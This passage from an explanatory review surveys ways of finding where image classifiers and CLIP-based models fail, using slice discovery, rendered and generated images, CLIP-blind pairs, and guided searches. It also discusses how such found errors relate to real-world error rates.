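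CB-SLICE also found causes of errors that nobody had planted. In one slice, the model mistook land birds for water birds mainly because it had wrongly predicted "medium size", and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background alone did not explain these errors well, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water. Domino's phrase matching, by contrast, gave "man" as the explanation for a set of errors on women's portraits.

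This kind of explanation requires a model built around concepts, and most web-scale vision models are not. Developers can add a concept layer to an existing network, but someone has to choose the concepts, and the explanation cannot include a cause they leave out.

### What people conclude from the slices

A slice helps a developer only if it leads to a correct belief about the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience. The students saw groups of 20 photographs without knowing whether each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the model's errors. For each group, they described where they thought the model did badly.

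The researchers then searched the same collection for photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They called a description correct if accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
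| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Some checks used as few as 15 photographs, but a description that made no difference would pass such a check only about 7% of the time, so luck explains little of the 35%. People who look through a few random errors often notice a real pattern.

PlaneSpot had been better than Domino at recovering planted blind spots in photographs, but here it led to fewer correct descriptions. Results on planted blind spots may therefore be a poor guide to which method helps people more.

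Slices that looked convincing were no more reliable than the rest. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues think the programs pick out the errors within a group of similar pictures and leave out the successes, as in the zebra example. Earlier researchers had often judged slices by whether they could find a common theme, but this result shows that finding one is not enough to establish that the model fails on that kind of picture.

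People also disagreed about how to describe the slices. Three students described each one, and they all gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot and three different descriptions for 30%. A company that relies on one engineer's description may therefore collect the wrong pictures, so there is good reason to test several descriptions of the same slice.

### Auditing CLIP with CLIP

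Domino and similar methods rely on CLIP to group and describe images, so if the audited model is CLIP itself, its blind spots may also affect the audit. This matters less for locating errors than for explaining them. In zero-shot classification, the image's embedding alone determines the label, so the errors within a class occupy definite regions of the embedding space, where a program can find them.

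The descriptions of slices are harder to trust. If CLIP labels guide canes "ski pole" because their embeddings lie closer to that name, a program that describes the slice using the same encoders is likely to output "ski poles" too, and the developer will not learn that the model has trouble with guide canes. Similarly, Csurka and colleagues found that their method struggled to describe the errors of an ImageNet classifier that confused acoustic guitars with electric guitars and banjos. They attribute this to CLIP's difficulty in telling such similar classes apart.

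Grouping also works less well when the images share a property that CLIP barely represents. Kamath and colleagues found that contrastive image-text models do little better than guessing on questions about position, so grouping by CLIP embeddings is unlikely to put together all the pictures in which a bicycle is to the left of a car. In the test with drawings, all four methods were less likely to find blind spots that depended on the position of a shape. Not all of them use CLIP, so CLIP's embeddings cannot be the only reason.

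A developer can reduce the circularity by using a different encoder, such as DINOv3, and asking people to write the descriptions. Geirhos and colleagues found that models trained on similar pictures make similar errors, so the audit would still not be fully independent. Eyuboglu and colleagues similarly warn that any embeddings learned from the web may make errors on underrepresented groups harder to find. Most of the models in these experiments were ordinary classifiers or detectors, so there is little direct evidence of how much an audit of CLIP would miss.

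### What the collection does not contain

Grouping methods cannot find errors on kinds of images that are missing from the collection, as guide canes are from the usual tests. Errors under rare conditions are nearly as hard to find. If one bicycle photograph in 1,000 shows a bicycle under water, a collection of 2,000 bicycle photographs will have about two, and even if the model fails on both, two errors are too few to form a slice.

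Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the range of images limits what their method can discover. Their language model could still propose "bicycle under water" without being given such a picture, but to test the idea, someone would have to photograph submerged bicycles or generate pictures of them.

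## Searching for errors with generated and simulated images

A tester who wants pictures of submerged bicycles can render them from a three-dimensional model, generate them from a written prompt, or use a program to search the billions of photographs on the web. These methods can supply images that a fixed collection may lack, but they can also introduce errors of their own.

### Rendered scenes

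With a renderer, the experimenter sets the angle, distance, background and light, so every picture comes with exact labels. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that automates tests on rendered images. The user supplies 3D models of objects and backgrounds, lists the properties to vary, and picks a rule for choosing combinations, such as a regular grid. The program renders the scenes, runs the vision model on them and records which ones the model gets wrong.

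ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet, was tested on images of a coffee mug placed in 408 backgrounds. It recognised the mug best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities. Qu and Xie found that objects are harder to recognise alongside things they rarely appear with, which would suggest the opposite result. Clutter explains this result better, because the network misclassified the mug more often in backgrounds with more edges.

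A renderer also makes it quick to test a guess about causes. The network did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, and Leclerc and colleagues suspected this was because mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee. They filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. One author went from the guess to this result in less than a day.

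*PUG* (2023) describes more realistic pictures made with a video-game engine. One collection contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles, 215,040 pictures in all. Another has 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes and more variables, including light, but it changes only one variable at a time and so needs only 88,328 pictures. Covering every combination would take about 6.6 billion pictures. If each of the project's 64 graphics processors made one picture per second, that would take more than three years.

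The table shows average accuracy on the second collection as each property varied.

| Model and training images | ImageNet | Object turned about its vertical axis | Object tipped sideways | Size | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 400 million | 62.9% | 41.6% | 20.9% | 40.1% | 24.4% | 5.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 2 billion | 66.6% | 43.8% | 21.8% | 42.2% | 26.0% | 3.3% |
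| CLIP ViT-L/14, 400 million | 72.8% | 51.8% | 26.4% | 50.6% | 33.0% | 4.3% |
| DINOv2, 142 million | 84.5% | 47.5% | 28.5% | 43.1% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
| BiT, 300 million | 80.3% | 42.1% | 22.8% | 37.3% | 20.5% | 6.3% |
| Swin, ImageNet only | 83.6% | 56.9% | 34.2% | 52.9% | 42.0% | 19.1% |

Training the smaller CLIP model on five times as much data changed its score on each property by less than three points. Swin, which was trained on far fewer images than the others, scored highest on all five properties. Across all the models tested, ImageNet accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with these scores, so the linear trend that Miller and colleagues found for photographs does not extend to this collection. Every model scored so low on light that some scenes may be too dark or too bright for anyone to see the object, though only a test with people could confirm this.

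### Drawing a failure region

In an invented example, a tester renders bicycles at four camera angles and four distances, with 100 pictures at each of the 16 settings. At 0° the camera is level with the bicycle, and at 90° it is directly above. The table shows the error rates.

| Camera angle | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 30° | 6% | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| 60° | 22% | 18% | 31% | 46% |
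| 90° | 35% | 33% | 52% | 68% |

Suppose the tester counts an error rate above 30% as failure. To draw the edge of the failure region, the tester assumes the error rate changes evenly between neighbouring settings. At 7 m it rises from 14% at 30° to 46% at 60°, so it reaches 30% at 45°. The same calculation puts the edge at about 59° for 5 m, 84° for 3 m and 78° for 1 m. The model should fail often on pictures above the line joining these points.

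Suppose that the model also fails on 90% of pictures taken at angles of 42° to 52° and distances of 3.5 to 4.5 m, perhaps because the handlebars hide the front wheel there. None of the 16 settings lies in this region. The tester's map predicts an error rate of about 17% at the region's centre, and rendering a million pictures at each of the 16 settings would not correct this prediction.

This region covers 1/54 of the whole range. A finer grid with steps of 10° and 1 m would have 70 settings and would hit the region, while 160 random settings would have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The number of pictures needed rises steeply with the number of variables. If a region covers a tenth of the range of each of six variables, it fills a millionth of the space, and the tester needs about three million random pictures for the same 95% chance.

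Leclerc and colleagues found a failure that depended on the combination of size and background. ResNet-18 was generally very good at recognising an orange at double size, but it failed at that size in one well-lit mountain scene. A tester who varied size and background separately would have missed this. The failure is also an exception to the rule Abbas and Deny found for pose and size, that accuracy when both change is the product of the accuracies when each changes alone.

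### Pictures from an image generator

A renderer varies only the properties that someone has listed. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, tried to do without the list. Their method has six steps:

1. Imagen, an image generator, makes many pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
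2. The classifier under test labels them, and the program keeps the errors.
3. The program groups errors that have the same wrong label and look alike.
4. Flamingo, a model that writes captions, describes the pictures, and the program combines its sentences into one description for each group.
5. Imagen makes new pictures from the description, and the program checks whether the error rate is higher than for the plain prompt.
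6. The program shortens the description and tests the parts separately, which might leave only "it is on a flower".

Step 5 serves the same purpose as collecting new photographs in slice discovery, but nobody has to take any photographs. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In these results, an answer was counted as an error only if the correct label was not among the network's top three predictions.

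| Object and wrong label | Condition found | Wrong label, plain prompt | Wrong label, with condition | Any error, plain → with condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat → snow leopard | Green background | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 0.11% → 0.64% |
| Fly → bee | On a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 0.48% → 4.11% |
| Crayfish → chainlink fence | In a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 0.93% → 6.31% |

A net made the fence error about 3,700 times as common, but the network still made it on only 2% of the pictures. The search therefore found conditions that raise the risk, but none under which this error is likely. It also required Imagen to generate 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats from the plain prompt before the network had labelled 20 of them "snow leopard".

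Wiles and colleagues then looked for the same errors in real photographs. They ran the method on 36 more pairs, each made up of an object and a wrong label, and downloaded the first 100 Google image search results for each prompt. In six cases, the condition made the error more common in the photographs too. The table shows four of these cases, with the photograph figures averaged over five ResNet-50 networks.

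| Object and wrong label | Condition | Generated pictures, plain → with condition | Photographs, plain → with condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin → hummingbird | Flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| African chameleon → agama | Orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse → submarine | On a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
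| Lighter → candle | With a flame | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

In the other 30 cases, the networks never gave the wrong label in question to a photograph, with or without the condition. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 photographs were too few. That is plausible for the rarer errors, but the network labelled 75% of generated envelopes with a red dot as "ping-pong ball", and an error that common would have shown up in 100 matching photographs. Either the image search returned few envelopes with red dots, or the generated envelopes looked more like balls than real ones do.

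The classifiers in this study were trained mainly on ImageNet. In 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues showed that generated pictures of three-legged peacocks can expose errors in current VLMs too, but the researchers chose the conditions themselves.

### Pairs that CLIP encodes alike

If a model gives nearly the same embedding to two inputs that mean different things, it has probably represented at least one of them badly. A program can search for such pairs without correct labels. It needs only a second model to check that the inputs differ in meaning.

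Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, applied this idea to CLIP's text encoder. Their program, MultiMon, searched collections of captions for pairs that a separate language model encoded differently, then picked the 150 of these with the most similar CLIP embeddings. GPT-4 described what the pairs had in common and identified 14 kinds of failure, including ignoring negation, confusing numbers, and treating "a few books" and "many books" alike. GPT-4 then wrote new pairs from these descriptions, and for 12 of the 14 kinds, CLIP encoded at least half of the new pairs too similarly.

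Without the pairs, language models named only two of the 14. Guessing without seeing any errors worked better in *GH-ESD*, perhaps because experts had chosen the error slices in that test.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applies the idea to images. The researchers searched ImageNet and a part of LAION for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's embeddings and below 0.6 in DINOv2's, and called these CLIP-blind pairs. A pair might show the same kind of dog facing left and facing right. They wrote 300 simple questions about the differences in 150 pairs, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. Guessing would get both questions right for 25% of the pairs, and only GPT-4V and Gemini, of the VLMs tested, did better than that. GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people.

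GPT-4 sorted the differences into nine kinds. The researchers then tested ten contrastive image-text models on 15 pairs of each kind. A model had to match both pictures in a pair to the right descriptions.

| What differs within the pair | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | Best of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13% | 27% |
| Presence of a particular feature | 13% | 27% |
| State and condition | 20% | 73% |
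| Number | 20% | 40% |
| Position and surroundings | 13% | 33% |
| Colour and appearance | 53% | 67% |
| Structure | 20% | 47% |
| Text | 7% | 27% |
| Viewpoint | 13% | 53% |

*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger models and more data helped only with colour and state. Each row of the table covers 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by almost seven points, and small differences mean little. The first model also looks worse than the others partly because the researchers used its network design to find the CLIP-blind pairs.

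Some of these weaknesses carried over to VLMs built on CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP's image encoder, did badly on the same kinds of difference as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. But there were only nine kinds, so a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.93. Some kinds may also be hard for every model, as Kim and Moon found for visual tasks in general.

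Changing the VLM itself gives better evidence. LLaVA answered more of the questions correctly when the researchers added DINOv2's representation of the picture to its own, so at least part of the problem lay in its original encoder. However, the test is biased towards DINOv2, because the researchers had selected pairs of images whose DINOv2 embeddings differed.

Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and a VLM could learn to use that difference. Forecasts based on CLIP-blind pairs may therefore fail for newer VLMs, even those with the same kind of encoder. The VLMs in Kamath and colleagues' tests had nearly solved questions about position by 2024.

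### Searches guided by a person

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a program that helps a user search real photographs for a model's errors. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and the program uses CLIP to find matching pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs. The user marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong. The program then combines the topic's embedding with those of up to three marked pictures, preferably errors, and looks for photographs with embeddings close to the result. If the first errors show snow on the signs, the next pictures will contain more snow. A language model, GPT-3, suggests further topics.

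Forty people with training in machine learning tried AdaVision for 15 to 20 minutes. They also used a plain version that searched only by the words of the topic. They found nearly twice as many errors with AdaVision, and 12 of the 40 found at least two separate weaknesses with it, compared with one person using the plain version. Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. A large ImageNet classifier labelled pictures of kitchen worktops "microwave" when they contained no microwave.

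The groups people found with AdaVision had failure rates two to three times as high as those found by Domino, which searched only a fixed set of images. AdaVision still depends on CLIP to find images, so it will work poorly for topics that involve position.

### Searches guided by a reward

Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, replaced most of the human guidance with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The actions here were changes to a photograph's rotation, darkness and colour saturation, in 125 combinations. The program received a reward when the classifier gave a wrong answer, and a larger one when the classifier was more confident in it. It kept an estimate Q of the value of each action a for each picture s, and in its detailed search it updated the estimate after every step:

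new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the changed picture, the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. Plotting the estimates over the three kinds of change gives a map of where the classifier fails, which Sagar and colleagues call a failure landscape.

| Classifier | Failures found by random search | Failures found by reinforcement learning |
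|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 33 | 499 |
| ResNet-50 | 22 | 153 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 13 | 109 |

These counts do not measure how many different weaknesses the program found, because a program that has found a bad combination gets more reward by returning to it. Sagar and colleagues also report the entropy of each search's actions, which measures how widely the search spread them. If they measured it in bits, random search on AlexNet spread its actions as widely as if it had used about 121 of the 125 combinations equally often, and reinforcement learning as if it had used only about 52. A tester could try all 125 combinations, so the method is more useful for larger problems. Sagar and colleagues ran it with up to 15,625 combinations.

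A person then decides which failures matter. For example, an engineer can ignore failures in snow for a car that will drive only in a tropical city. Retraining the classifiers on the chosen failures made those failures rarer, but smaller peaks appeared at other combinations.

### Errors that the generator makes

With these methods, an apparent error may come from a faulty picture rather than from the vision model. Wiles and colleagues found that Imagen drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts. ResNet-50 labelled flies on flowers as "bee" half as often, so all of those apparent errors could in principle have been correct labels for pictures of bees.

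Another of their results makes it unlikely that Imagen often drew bees instead of flies. They repeated the test with ViT-B/8, a more accurate network, which classified only 0.0027% of flies on flowers as bees, compared with 0.72% for ResNet-50. ViT-B/8 would probably have recognised the bees if there had been many. Running a stronger model on the same pictures is an easy check, though it can't detect a flaw in a picture that causes both models to make the same mistake.

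Testers can also check with a second generator. ResNet-50 labelled none of 30 DALL-E 2 images of ordinary flies "bee", but it gave that label to nine of 30 images of flies on flowers. But generators can share faults. Tong and colleagues gave pairs of prompts to four versions of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% of pairs from a version of the program that started from random captions. A tester who asks such a generator for "a bicycle without a front wheel" may get an ordinary bicycle and then record the vision model's correct answer as an error.

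A renderer produces the scene it is given, but a 3D model can look unlike the real object. ResNet-18 recognised the rendered bowl in *3DB* only 17.5% of the time in an easy pose on a white background, although it recognised 84% of ImageNet's bowls. To test whether the network made the same errors on real objects, Leclerc and colleagues picked five rendered scenes per object that it got right and five that it got wrong, then recreated them in a real room and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Because half of the renderings were errors, chance agreement would be 50%, which gives an error consistency κ of 0.70. Agreement was higher for the bowl, the mug and a sandal than for metal objects such as a hammer, so the bowl may have been unusual rather than badly rendered.

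This is the most convincing of the checks, but it covers only one room and one small network. It also requires someone to own the object and arrange the scene, which rendering was meant to avoid.

### From errors found to errors in use

A model's error rate in use depends on how often each condition occurs there:

error rate in use = Σ (share of users' pictures with the condition × error rate under the condition)

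A search can estimate the second factor but not the first, and the frequencies in an image generator's output are a poor substitute for the first. By one estimate that Wiles and colleagues mention, only one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9 of 100 crayfish pictures generated by Imagen included a blue one. A model that failed on every blue crayfish and no others would have an error rate of 9% on the generated pictures and 0.01% on crayfish in the wild. A tester who knows both frequencies can correct for this by counting each generated blue crayfish as about a 900th of a picture. But people are more likely to photograph a crayfish if it is blue, so the right frequency for a photo service is higher than one in 10,000, and a tester can measure it only from the users' photographs.

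Generated pictures can also make a model look better than it is. On pictures generated from the plain prompts, ResNet-50 failed on 0.11% of Persian cats, 0.48% of flies and 0.93% of crayfish. On ImageNet's test photographs of the same animals, it failed on 16%, 8% and 18%. Imagen seems to produce typical, clearly visible animals, so a low error rate on its pictures is weak evidence of a low error rate on ordinary photographs.

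Guided searches overstate the error rate because they look for errors. AdaVision's users were told to change topic after finding 8 to 10 errors, so the number they found depended on the time available and the topics they chose. New photographs from the same groups give a fairer figure. The large ImageNet classifier was 72.6% accurate on these, and 91.2% accurate after retraining on the errors that users had found. These figures apply only to those groups, and a rare group adds little to the overall error rate.

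Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Ruling out serious weaknesses in a given use would require images of every combination of conditions that matters, and enough of them to catch failures confined to a very narrow range of images. A generator prompted for a lawnmower will almost never produce one falling from the sky, although ImageNet contains such a photograph. The method can also miss conditions that a person might easily guess. For Persian cats, it settled on green backgrounds, but the network mistook the cats for snow leopards five times as often when they were walking in snow.
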